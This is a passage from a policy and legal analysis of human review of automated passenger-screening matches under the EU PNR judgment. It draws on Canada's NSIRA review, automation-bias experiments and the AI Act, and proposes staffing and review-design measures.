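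Haitsma's figures support this argument less well. He treats a 99.7% false positive rate in Germany in 2019, and an Austrian finding that only 0.1% of automated matches were correct, as evidence of ineffective criteria. But his totals do not separate rule matches from database matches. If most were database matches, missing birth dates could explain much of the error. Reviewers did have an enormous number of bad matches to clear, which supports his point that heavy workloads make mistakes more likely.

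Haitsma also faults the Court for relying on human review without discussing automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. He cites research on officials who follow or reject a computer's output according to their own prejudices. The Court's demands for clear rules, objective criteria and documentation partly address these problems, since an inspector can compare a reviewer's reasons with the file. They would do less about a reviewer who gives acceptable reasons for every match but searches harder for reasons when the passenger has a foreign name.

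Haitsma sees a similar weakness in the Court's requirements for non-discriminatory databases. Units must not use biased entries, but the Court did not explain how they should verify lists compiled by other authorities, sometimes in other countries. The police must ensure that the unit's review was lawful, although the unit wrote the criteria for it. Haitsma concludes that the police can do little more than check that the reviewer followed the unit's procedure. That seems right for discrimination that shows only as a pattern across many passengers, but in an individual case, an officer who receives the reviewer's reasons can still recognise one that rests on religion or origin.

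Haitsma suggests that judges may lack expertise in algorithmic discrimination, and he recommends training and the use of court-appointed experts. But the Court considered observations from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which had published a guide to preventing unlawful profiling in 2018, and from the European Data Protection Supervisor. Because it had this expert advice, whatever use it made of it, a lack of expertise is only part of the explanation.

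The Belgian court had asked about the Directive's meaning and validity, so writing guidance for statisticians was arguably not the Court's job, but someone still has to write it. Haitsma recommends several sources to judges, including a framework for assessing risk profiles that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published in 2021. The framework might be more useful to the analysts who write the rules.

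### The Canadian review

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2017) reported that the Canada Border Services Agency used age, gender and nationality, among other factors, to select air passengers. Canada's independent intelligence watchdog, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), later examined the border agency's actual screening rules and whether it could justify using such factors. NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* covered the programme between November 2020 and September 2021.

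The agency received data on 33.9 million arriving travellers in 2019–20 and selected passengers in two ways. Software compared every passenger with "scenarios", the Canadian equivalent of pre-determined criteria. Officers also picked flights they considered risky and used their own judgement to choose passengers from the lists. In both cases, an officer then researched the passenger in government databases and open sources, including social media. If the research did not "negate" the initial risk, the officer issued a "target", which sent the passenger for closer examination at the airport.

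Paragraph 204 of the PNR judgment requires European reviewers to discard a match unless facts support a suspicion. Under the Canadian approach, by contrast, a passenger selected partly because of nationality or sex remains a concern until an officer finds a reason to drop the matter.

NSIRA examined all the scenarios that were active on 26 May 2021, the supporting documents for 12 of them, and 83 targets from early 2021. In 11 of the 12 scenarios, the border agency did not adequately justify its indicators. For nine, the agency could not find one or more of the documents it had cited. Four scenarios relied on information more than five years old, and for one the agency used speculative claims from an opinion article. In 11 cases, NSIRA had too little information to judge whether an indicator reflected a trend among travellers or only a few past incidents.

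Some scenarios used age, sex or national or ethnic origin directly, and others used details closely related to them. The border agency had tried to avoid relying mainly on such characteristics by adding indicators of behaviour, but some of these, such as travelling on a passport, were so broad that they excluded few people. The national security scenarios differed, but together they focused disproportionately on one profile of passenger, a profile withheld from the published version. An official who approved each scenario separately could easily have missed this, and NSIRA found no clear evidence that anyone regularly assessed the scenarios' combined effect.

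NSIRA found a risk of discrimination in the border agency's targeting, but reported that a firm conclusion would require more information on how the selection affected different groups. The agency did not break down the passengers at each stage by group. It also did not track the results of random examinations, so nobody could tell whether its targeting worked better than random selection. On average, a quarter of all targets led to enforcement action or useful intelligence. For the sampled scenarios, the rate ranged from 4.8% to 72.7%.

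The officers' own selections were even harder to assess because officers did not consistently record why they had chosen a flight or passenger. NSIRA could only infer their reasons from the 59 resulting targets in its sample. An inspector can at least question a written scenario, so replacing software with human judgement would not necessarily make screening fairer or easier to check.

In the response NSIRA published, the border agency agreed with all five recommendations but maintained that it was "satisfied that justification for triaging and targeting practices exist". It treated the problem mainly as one of poor documentation. That explanation may be right for some scenarios, since its staff could draw on a large body of intelligence. But the claim cannot be verified because the documents are missing, and for four scenarios nothing in the files linked the indicators to a confirmed breach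 of the law. The agency promised to record the justification for each indicator and to continue its annual reviews of scenarios. It also described work on how to collect data about different groups, but gave no date for completing it.

NSIRA wanted a separate unit to collect and analyse this data in depersonalised form, so that the officers who select passengers would never see it. Castanet's *Spy watchdog flags risk of bias in Canada Revenue Agency audits* covered another NSIRA review, of 37 tax audits of charities over terrorism concerns. NSIRA believed that 67% were aimed at Islamic organisations and 19% at Sikh ones, but could not conclude that the selection was biased because the tax agency had not collected the necessary data. The agency then rejected a recommendation to collect it, citing privacy law.

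European units could not adopt NSIRA's proposal in full, because Article 13(4) prevents them from sorting bookings by ethnic origin or religion. However, Article 13(4) does not list sex, age or nationality, and the Directive allows units to analyse bookings to update their criteria. A unit could therefore use the advance passenger information it already has to compare match and discard rates by sex, age group and nationality, both for each rule and for all its rules together. This would reveal the kind of imbalance that NSIRA found in Canada, where the scenarios together gave disproportionate attention to certain nationalities and sexes.

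## What studies show about reviewers' independence

EU law relies on reviewers to notice when an automated match is wrong. A unit's procedures can give them the chance to do so, but finding out whether they do requires evidence about their behaviour.

### Inside the units

There is little direct evidence from passenger screening. In 2020 and 2021, Glouftsios and Leese (*Epistemic fusion*, 2022) interviewed 13 people about the analysis of airline bookings, nine of them from three Passenger Information Units. Few units were willing to talk to outsiders, and two of the three that did considered themselves among the most advanced in the EU, so the interviews may make the average unit look better than it is.

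The staff did not describe blind trust in the computer, and the errors they regularly see give them good reason to doubt a match. One interviewee said that when a rule flags people, "in most cases, the hits are good guys". Analysts test their rules on stored bookings and tighten any that flag too many people. One interviewee put the limit at about two passengers per flight. Another described a "Mr Extra Seat" who seemed to be on seventy flights at once, because the system had merged the bookings of passengers who paid for an additional seat.

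However, the researchers interviewed staff about their work and did not test it. The interviewees spoke mainly about cleaning data and writing rules, and much less about how they uphold or discard individual matches. A reviewer can believe that most matches are wrong and still confirm a particular one. Canada's intelligence watchdog read individual files when it inspected the border agency's targeting, but officers had often not recorded why they chose a passenger.

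The high discard rate in the European Commission's figures does not prove that reviewers reject the right matches, because a unit that discarded five in six matches at random would report the same rate. Testing whether people can tell good matches from bad ones requires cases with known answers, and researchers have mostly used faces.

### Comparing faces

Comparing faces is a small part of passenger screening. Bookings contain no photographs, so the border officers who meet the passenger usually do it. But the task resembles reviewing a database match, because both require someone to decide whether two records belong to the same person.

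White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Students came to the officers' desks, and the officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed that student or a similar-looking one. They accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Real checks are often harder. The study's genuine photographs were only a few days old, and its impostors came from a small and varied group of students, whereas a fraudster can look for a passport whose owner resembles him.

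The passport officers in the research had worked in the job for more than eight years on average, but length of service did not predict accuracy in any of three tests. In one test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs. The officers took much longer over each pair and did slightly better in only one of the four conditions. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. White and colleagues pointed out that passport officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. The same is true of reviewers in units that hear little back from the police.

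A second study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), recreated a check that Australian passport staff use to find people applying under a second name. Software compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million passport images and returned the eight most similar faces. For each list, participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that he was not there. Half the lists included him.

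The 24 passport officers who did this check as part of their normal work were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a group of 48 untrained people. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their day on detailed facial comparison, scored 69.1%. They picked a wrong face less often than the others, but they overlooked the applicant just as often when he was in the list.

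Part of the difficulty came from the software, because a search of a million faces will find eight strangers who look very like the applicant, leaving the reviewer with the faces that are hardest to tell apart. Name matching has a similar problem, since a longer wanted list will contain more people who share a name, and perhaps a year of birth, with an innocent passenger. Face recognition has improved considerably since 2015, which changes the error rate of the whole system but does not make the strangers in the list easier to tell apart from the applicant.

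White and colleagues warned that real performance could be worse than their test suggested. They included the applicant in half the lists, but by some estimates only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and people who check identity documents miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. In a Passenger Information Unit, correct matches are rare, so a reviewer who has discarded many namesakes in a row may also discard a correct match.

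### When the computer answers first

The candidate lists in the Australian study did not show participants which face the software had identified as correct, but a reviewer of automated matches always starts with the computer's result. Several experiments have examined the effect of seeing that result first.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) asked people to compare pairs of faces that already had a label on the screen, such as "same" or "different". Most labels were right, but accuracy fell in all three experiments when a label was wrong. Fysh and Bindemann also cite earlier work in which people became worse at spotting mismatches under time pressure and over a long session.

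Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked several hundred volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some volunteers saw a verdict attributed to a computer, others saw one attributed to a person, and the rest saw none. The verdict moved ratings by a full step on the response scale. The effect was the same for both sources, although the volunteers had less confidence in people's ability to identify faces than in computers'.

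The volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well with a verdict as without it, but the verdict changed how much resemblance they required before they called two faces the same. Suppose a reviewer normally accepts a pair when the resemblance seems to her at least seven out of ten, and the word "match" on her screen lowers that to six. She will then accept more true matches and more false ones, although she looks as carefully as before. In a Passenger Information Unit, every case she reviews is already labelled a match, so she never works at her normal threshold.

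A verdict from a person has the same effect as one from a computer, which matters for the second human check in EU law. When the unit sends a confirmed match to the airport, the police officer receives a colleague's conclusion along with the computer's. If the officer behaves like the volunteers, he will need less evidence to accept the match, and his opinion will not be independent of his colleague's.

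Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Software compared passers-by with a watch list, and officers on the street judged its alerts. Fussey and Murray analysed 42 alerts, of which officers judged 16 not credible and decided to act on the other 26. Officers lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that eight of these 22 matches were correct and 14 were wrong.

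The officers rejected 38% of the computer's alerts, a rate that alone would make them seem reasonably independent. But even if all 16 rejections were correct, they caught only 16 of at least 30 false alerts, just over half at most. Fussey and Murray also described a presumption in favour of intervening. The force has since used newer software, so the number of false alerts in the trials is out of date, but the change does not show how officers judge the false alerts that remain.

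### Officials with risk scores

A rule match resembles a risk score more than a photograph because no document can confirm it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines officials who used a risk score in real cases, and provides the clearest example of independent judgement in this research.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the authorities should investigate. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as the family's earlier contact with welfare services and the police. If the software estimates a high enough risk of a child being removed from home, the report becomes a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

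The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the software had calculated scores from incomplete information. The researchers worked out the score each report should have received and compared it with the one the worker saw. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This qualifies the concern that officials who need permission to disagree will not do so.

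The study has two limitations. The displayed score was usually close to the correct one, and the comparison measures whether workers came closer to what the software would have recommended without the fault, not whether they made the right decision for the child. Still, the workers could not see the corrected score, so they must have found the relevant facts elsewhere. They had the caller's account and could open the family's records.

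Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, in which people follow a computer's output mainly when it fits a stereotype. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made a decision about a teacher's contract. They had a prediction of the teacher's performance, from an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that could contradict it.

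In the first experiment, with 605 people, and the second, with 904, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the human expert. The researchers therefore found no automation bias. But they measured it by comparing the two advisers, so participants could have given both too much weight. Howard and colleagues' volunteers did roughly that when a computer and a person influenced them equally.

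The second experiment also found selective adherence. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again it made no difference whether the adviser was human. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce this result. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such discrimination. That may be right, but the participants' profession also differed from that in the earlier experiments, so the design cannot separate the effect of the scandal from that of profession. The officials may also have avoided answers that they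 knew would look bad.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations did not increase their trust. Officers who behave this way will reject some bad advice because it conflicts with what they know, but will also reject good advice that conflicts with their prejudices.

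De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research that found a similar pattern in real American cases. When deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. These independent judgements widened the racial gap. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of good review unless one also knows whose scores the officials overrode.

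### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre directly tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Its report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is the most recent of these studies, but the experiment took place in the summer of 2023. The participants were 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from human resources and half from banking.

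The researchers first gave 528 members of the public two tasks. In one, participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received money from a lender and decided how much of it to return. Each professional then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring a worker or approving a loan, and earned more if that person had added up more sets or returned more money. The professionals saw six facts about each person, including gender, nationality, education and an interview score.

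About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI tool that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" tool that ignored both. The researchers told those with a tool which kind it was, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

According to the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by the same researchers, the warning made no measurable difference to how closely the professionals followed the advice. They relied on both tools to a similar, low degree. Even when a tool rated one candidate clearly higher than the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always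 following the tool.

Advice that people mostly ignored still changed the results. Professionals who worked alone favoured women, those with the fair tool treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic tool favoured men. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians. A weak influence can produce a clear bias if it pushes thousands of decisions in the same direction. An inspector who only checked whether reviewers approve everything would miss this bias.

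Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals suffered from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is good, and not from automation bias. They also conclude that people followed the generic tool more often when it agreed with their own preferences, which goes further than their analysis supports. Professionals who preferred a certain type of candidate chose that type more often, but to the same extent with either tool as with no tool. The experiment provides good evidence that people's biases persist when they use a fair tool, but much weaker evidence that they follow the tool selectively.

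The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge the employer's guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to depart from the tool's advice, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been correct.

### Why the results differ

Some reviewers in these studies recognised the computer's errors, and others did little better than chance. The information available to them may best explain the difference. The call workers in Pennsylvania heard the caller and could read the family's records, which gave them evidence that the faulty score did not reflect. The people who compared labelled faces had only the two faces and the label. The professionals in the European experiment had the same six facts that the generic tool used, and could correct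 it only by applying their own preferences. A reviewer needs information that the computer has not used, or has used badly, to have a good reason to disagree with it.

Expertise matters too, but time in the job is a poor measure of it, since neither Australian study found that longer service made officers more accurate. The seven specialist examiners did much better than ordinary staff, but White and colleagues could not say whether this was due to their extra training, their work alongside other specialists or an existing ability that may have led them to choose the job. The size of their advantage is also uncertain because there were only seven of them.

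Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked at another kind of expertise, familiarity with AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make a reviewer trust the computer more. But the study measured what people already knew and did not train anyone, and people with some knowledge of AI may differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, not military staff, and general knowledge of AI may matter little to a reviewer whose computer applies a rule she can read.

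Time pressure generally makes people rely more on the computer. The face-matching tests allowed 10 or 18 seconds for a decision. A Passenger Information Unit usually has hours before a flight lands, but a reviewer with a long queue may have only a few minutes per match. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, lists a lack of time, context or skills among the reasons why officials approve a computer's decision without really examining it. He adds that some may follow the computer to reduce their responsibility.

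The evidence on warnings is less consistent. Telling people that a tool might discriminate had no visible effect in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The Dutch civil servants, who had lived through a national scandal, showed no selective adherence. Other research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people rely less on a computer after seeing it repeat a mistake. Experience of errors may therefore affect people more than a general warning, although no study here compared the two directly. A reviewer who has discarded twenty matches from one rule because an airline records every payment as cash will probably doubt the rule's next match, but she may not doubt a different rule with a different fault.

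The consequences of a miss can lead reviewers to accept a system's output or to reject it. In Maryland, calculation errors made some sentencing recommendations too lenient and others too harsh. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to accept the mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences and to discount the mistakenly harsh ones. Police officers who act on an alert fear letting a wanted person go, which could explain the presumption in favour of intervening in London. The same fear may lead passenger reviewers to confirm doubtful matches, even though the rarity of correct matches encourages them to discard doubtful ones. The experiments do not show which tendency is stronger in a particular unit.

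De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people who have to answer for their decisions show less automation bias, so accountability may help reviewers stay independent. But the effect probably depends on what they have to answer for. If superiors question reviewers only after a missed terrorist and never after a needless search, reviewers will learn to confirm matches.

An organisation's habits can also keep individuals from acting on their doubts. Horowitz and Kahn recall two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and three people died. The automated system had made an error, and the crews routinely left it on its automatic settings. An operator who distrusted the system would have had to break with that practice under extreme time pressure.

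### What carries over to passenger screening

None of these experiments used passenger records, so their error rates do not transfer to the review of passenger matches. Passport officers accepted 14% of false photographs, but this does not show that a unit's reviewers wrongly accept 14% of false matches. The ways in which people fail are more likely to transfer, but to different degrees for the two kinds of match.

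De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, which already have a right answer that someone could in principle find, from predictions about the future. Research has mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as flying an aircraft or reading a medical scan, and algorithm aversion in predictions. Reviewing a database match is diagnostic, because the passenger either is or is not the person on the list. On this account, the main danger is that a reviewer accepts the computer's identification without noticing, for example, that the birth dates differ. She can avoid this simply by comparing the details one by one.

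Rule matches fit neither category well. Whether a man from Lima has cocaine in his suitcase is a fact, but the reviewer cannot open the suitcase, so she has to estimate a probability from his booking, as if she were predicting. In such cases the professionals in the European experiment fell back on their own preferences, and the Dutch police officers on intuition. A unit should therefore worry less about reviewers confirming every rule match than about them discarding some passengers' matches more readily than others'.

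Suppose a rule flags 100 passengers from each of two ethnic groups, and the cases are equally weak. Reviewers look a little harder for innocent explanations when a passenger reminds them of their own relatives, so they discard 90 matches in one group and 60 in the other. This reduces the total harm, because reviewers discard 75% of the matches overall and officers stop far fewer people from both groups than the computer flagged. But it also introduces discrimination, because the computer treated the groups equally and one group is now four times as likely as the other to face a search.

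Passenger review has one advantage over the decisions tested in the hiring and lending experiments. The professionals in those experiments chose between two people, so every error benefited one at the expense of the other. A passenger reviewer can only uphold or discard what the computer has flagged, so she cannot add an innocent passenger to the list. If she upholds every flag, the police receive the same names they would have received without her. But she also cannot correct the computer when it overlooks someone. Psychologists count failing to act because no alarm sounded as a form of automation bias.

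The age of these studies also matters less for passenger screening than for other uses of AI. They predate today's AI systems, and people may rely differently on a tool that gives reasons in fluent sentences. But a unit that complies with the PNR judgment gives reviewers a name on a list or a booking that fits a written rule, which is closer to the simple labels and scores in the earlier experiments than to a conversation with a current AI model. The comparison would fail if a unit added an AI assistant to summarise bookings, because the summaries would determine which facts reviewers saw.

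### Do oversight rules excuse bad tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) draws a much harsher conclusion from similar research. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions based solely on automation, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security, legitimise faulty tools, and allow agencies and software companies to blame the person at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

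The PNR judgment illustrates his concern. The Court of Justice of the European Union made the suitability of screening depend on human review. It had figures on how many matches reviewers discarded, but none on how accurately they chose which to discard. If reviewers are much worse at this than the Court assumed, its reasoning makes a weak tool look lawful. The individual reviewer is also easy to blame, because she makes the last decision before the police act.

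But besides relying on reviewers, the Court restricted the databases and criteria that the computer may use. Green would want limits of this kind, because they apply whether or not a reviewer is paying attention. His criticism applies more strongly to a rule that only bans solely automated decisions, such as Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive.

His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is also too broad for the evidence. The call workers in Pennsylvania were more likely to depart from a score when it was wrong, and the London officers stopped some false alerts from becoming street searches. Neither group came close to catching every error, but if a government kept the computer and removed the reviewers, the police would receive every error. Where reviewers discard five in six matches, removing them would send the police six times as many names, and officers at the airport would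 have to sort them out by stopping people.

A defender of Green's position could answer that the comparison is unfair, because a government without reviewers might have had to abandon or improve the tool. Reviewers can keep a bad rule in use by correcting its mistakes. If they discard 95 of every 100 matches, few travellers complain and nobody has a reason to rewrite the rule. The discards help to correct the rule only if analysts use them to revise it, as paragraph 201 of the PNR judgment requires.

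Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to submit both to public approval. He does not propose simply removing people from decisions, so passenger screening could keep its reviewers and still meet his standard. The case for reviewing database matches is fairly strong, because a careful person with a birth date can correct most mistakes of identity. There is much less support for reviewing rule matches. A state that defends an imprecise rule by pointing to its reviewers should have to show that they can tell a courier's booking from an ordinary traveller's, and a high discard rate does not prove that they can.

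## Staffing a review unit and testing its judgement

Under paragraph 180 of the PNR judgment, states must give the Passenger Information Unit, its data protection officer and the national supervisory authority the staff and means they need for their reviews. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not say how many reviewers that requires, how long they should spend on a match or how to tell whether they review well, so a unit's managers have to decide these points themselves. If they decide badly, the unit's published figures may look the same as those of a unit that does the work well.

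### The AI Act's duties, and whether they apply

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that police use to profile people when detecting crime and those that authorities use to assess whether someone who intends to enter a member state poses a security risk. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret, disregard or reverse their results, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the authority that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

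Requiring staff to be aware of automation bias is a modest standard. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about a biased tool made no measurable difference to how closely people followed it. A unit might therefore meet the requirement by giving its staff an hour's lecture on automation bias, without changing any of their decisions.

Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing data such as their faces with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Public authorities use the technology mostly in those fields, so legislators could drop the requirement for a second person in most of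 the cases that affect travellers. The rule does not cover passenger screening, because bookings contain no biometric data.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems described here, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems already in use.

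It is doubtful whether a typical passenger-screening program is an AI system. Under Article 3, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output such as a prediction or recommendation. Recital 12 excludes systems that apply "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A program that selects everyone who paid cash, booked late and flew from São Paulo applies such rules, as does one that looks for identical names on a wanted list.

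The contrary argument relies on the same recital, which counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI if they draw inferences from knowledge that people have encoded. An expert system that chains hundreds of rules to reach a diagnosis would qualify. A rule with four conditions only filters records, so the exclusion fits it better. The answer would change if a unit used a model trained to recognise different spellings of a name, or a scorecard that an algorithm had derived from past cases. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but need not, so freezing the model would not take it outside the Act.

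A unit that avoids machine learning, as paragraph 194 of the PNR judgment requires, is therefore probably not subject to the AI Act's oversight duties. This makes little practical difference, since the judgment already requires individual review, objective criteria and adequate staff. If the unit's software did count as AI, the unit could not avoid those duties by calling the match a preparatory step, because the Act's exemption for minor tasks does not cover systems that profile people.

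### Training and the power to discard

The European Commission reported in its 2020 review that it was funding an €855,000 project, led by Hungary, to train passenger-data staff. The EU also funded training in writing pre-determined criteria. This training helps reviewers understand a rule but does not teach them to decide whether a particular passenger is an exception to it.

The most useful training is probably practice on cases whose answers the trainer can reveal at once, because the police tell many reviewers little about how their real cases ended. The practice cases should include plenty of ordinary travellers, since an officer seconded from a drugs squad has spent years with traffickers' travel plans and may never have looked closely at how people book a flight to a funeral. Practising on old cases teaches old smuggling methods, so the unit would have to replace the cases regularly.

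Reviewers also need the power to discard a match themselves. Managers who fear missing a terrorist may want a supervisor to approve every discard. Pennsylvania's call workers still overrode wrong scores when they needed such approval, so the requirement does not stop everyone from disagreeing with the system, but it changes the results even if everyone is conscientious.

Suppose a unit receives 1,000 matches, of which 50 are true and 950 false. A reviewer forwards 90% of the true ones and, mistakenly, 20% of the false ones, so the police receive 45 true matches and 190 false ones. If an equally accurate supervisor checks only the discards and forwards those she thinks were wrongly rejected, the police will receive four or five more true matches and 152 more false ones. A unit might accept that trade-off for suspected terrorism, but for most other offences the extra false matches seem too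 many, because other people would lose time and privacy.

### Time for each match

Comparing passenger data with police databases produced 207,409 automated matches in Germany in 2024, according to government figures cited in the German parliament's paper *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*. That is about 570 a day, without counting rule matches. If each match took ten minutes to review, the unit would need 12 people each reviewing for eight hours every day of the year. At 20 minutes per match, it would need twice as many.

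In 2022 there were 441,608 such matches, according to another Bundestag paper. Spending ten minutes on each would have required 25 people a day. If the number of matches halves, the same staff have twice as long for each one, so better matching software can help review as much as hiring more reviewers.

A limit on the number of matches per shift is harder to evade than a fixed minimum time per match. An inspector can check a minimum time, but reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else, and a database match with two different birth dates may need only a minute. The limit also forces managers to decide what to do when the queue is too long. They cannot forward matches that nobody has reviewed, and hurried reviews would only hide the problem. They could suspend the rules whose matches reviewers almost always discard, which would lose few good cases and give reviewers more time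 for other matches.

Average workload is a misleading basis for staffing because reviewers have to assess each match before the flight lands. A unit with enough staff for a normal Tuesday may not have enough for the first Saturday of the school holidays, when ordinary families also make up more of the passengers.

### When to show the computer's reason

The face-matching experiments suggest that a reviewer who sees the word "match" before she opens the file may need less evidence to agree with it. One remedy is to have her study the booking and record her view before she sees why the computer selected it. Similarly, fingerprint examiners in some forensic laboratories record what they see in the mark from the crime scene before they look at the suspect's print.

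There are good arguments against hiding the reason for every match from the reviewer. Without it, she would have to read the whole record, including parts unrelated to the match, which takes longer and intrudes further on the passenger's privacy. She must see the rule at some point anyway, because paragraph 206 requires her to check whether it discriminates. She also knows that the computer flagged every file in her queue, so hiding the reason would not fully restore her independence. Adding unflagged passengers to the queue would solve that but would expose innocent people's bookings for the sake of an experiment, so invented bookings could be used instead.

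A partial version would work well for database matches. The screen could show the identifying details from the booking and the alert side by side but hide the offence until the reviewer has decided whether they describe the same person. The offence doesn't affect how closely the two birth dates match, but a reviewer may find it harder to let a passenger go when the alert is for murder than when it is for unpaid fines.

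For rule matches, the reviewer could read the booking and its history and note any ordinary explanation for the journey before opening the rule. This adds a few minutes per file. A unit with many rule matches could use this order for a random third of them and compare the results with the rest to see whether it makes a difference among its own staff.

### One reviewer or two

The PNR Directive requires only one reviewer. A second is most useful for matches that the first wants to forward. In the example of 1,000 matches, the first reviewer forwards 235. A second reviewer with the same error rates, working independently, would confirm about 40 of the 45 true matches and 38 of the 190 false ones. The police would receive 78 names instead of 235, and about half would be true matches rather than a fifth. This would add 235 reviews to the original 1,000.

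The gain from a second review depends on the reviewers' independence. If the second reviewer reads her colleague's reasons first, or both learned the same prejudices in the same police force, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If she simply copied his decisions, the police would still receive 235 names, each with two signatures. The second signature may also make an officer at the airport more confident in a match that only one person has checked. Managers should therefore hide the first opinion from the second reviewer and, where possible, pair reviewers from different services, such as customs and police.

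Losing four or five true matches is a real drawback. A unit could keep a single reviewer for terrorism and require two for other offences, or send a match to a third person only when the first two disagree. Legislators who wanted to drop the AI Act's two-person check for face recognition would have to weigh a similar trade-off, and their case would be weaker because the check adds little work. But the delay matters more in the street, because the person may have gone before a second officer has looked.

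### ETIAS, a design with two stages

ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation, divides human review between two offices. Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 requires the software to compare each application with EU and Interpol databases, a watch list and "screening rules". If the software finds no match, it issues the authorisation automatically. If it finds one, the file goes under Article 22 to a Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, which has 12 hours to check whether the application data correspond to the entry or rule. The unit deletes false matches. If the match is correct, or doubts remain about the applicant's identity, the file goes to a national unit, which assesses the risk and grants or refuses the authorisation under Article 26.

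The division suits database matches, because the Central Unit can concentrate on identity and the national unit on what the entry means. In some cases the Central Unit's check is decisive. If the Schengen system contains an alert refusing the applicant entry, the national unit must refuse the authorisation, so it cannot use discretion to make up for a mistake about her identity.

With screening rules, by contrast, human judgement comes only in the national unit. Article 33 describes the rules as an algorithm that profiles applicants by combinations of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A Central Unit official who checks whether a 24-year-old unemployed applicant fits a rule for unemployed people in their twenties is repeating the computer's work. Article 26 forbids the national unit to decide automatically on the basis of such a match and requires it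 to assess the risk individually in every case, so the match alone cannot justify a refusal.

The national unit's official will usually have less to go on than a reviewer of airline bookings. The application contains no luggage, payment or change history, and the rule has already used much of what it does contain. She can ask the applicant for documents or an interview, but may be reluctant when the queue is long. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) expected the PNR judgment's limits on opaque software to matter for ETIAS too. That seems correct, since an applicant also has a right to an effective remedy under the Charter.

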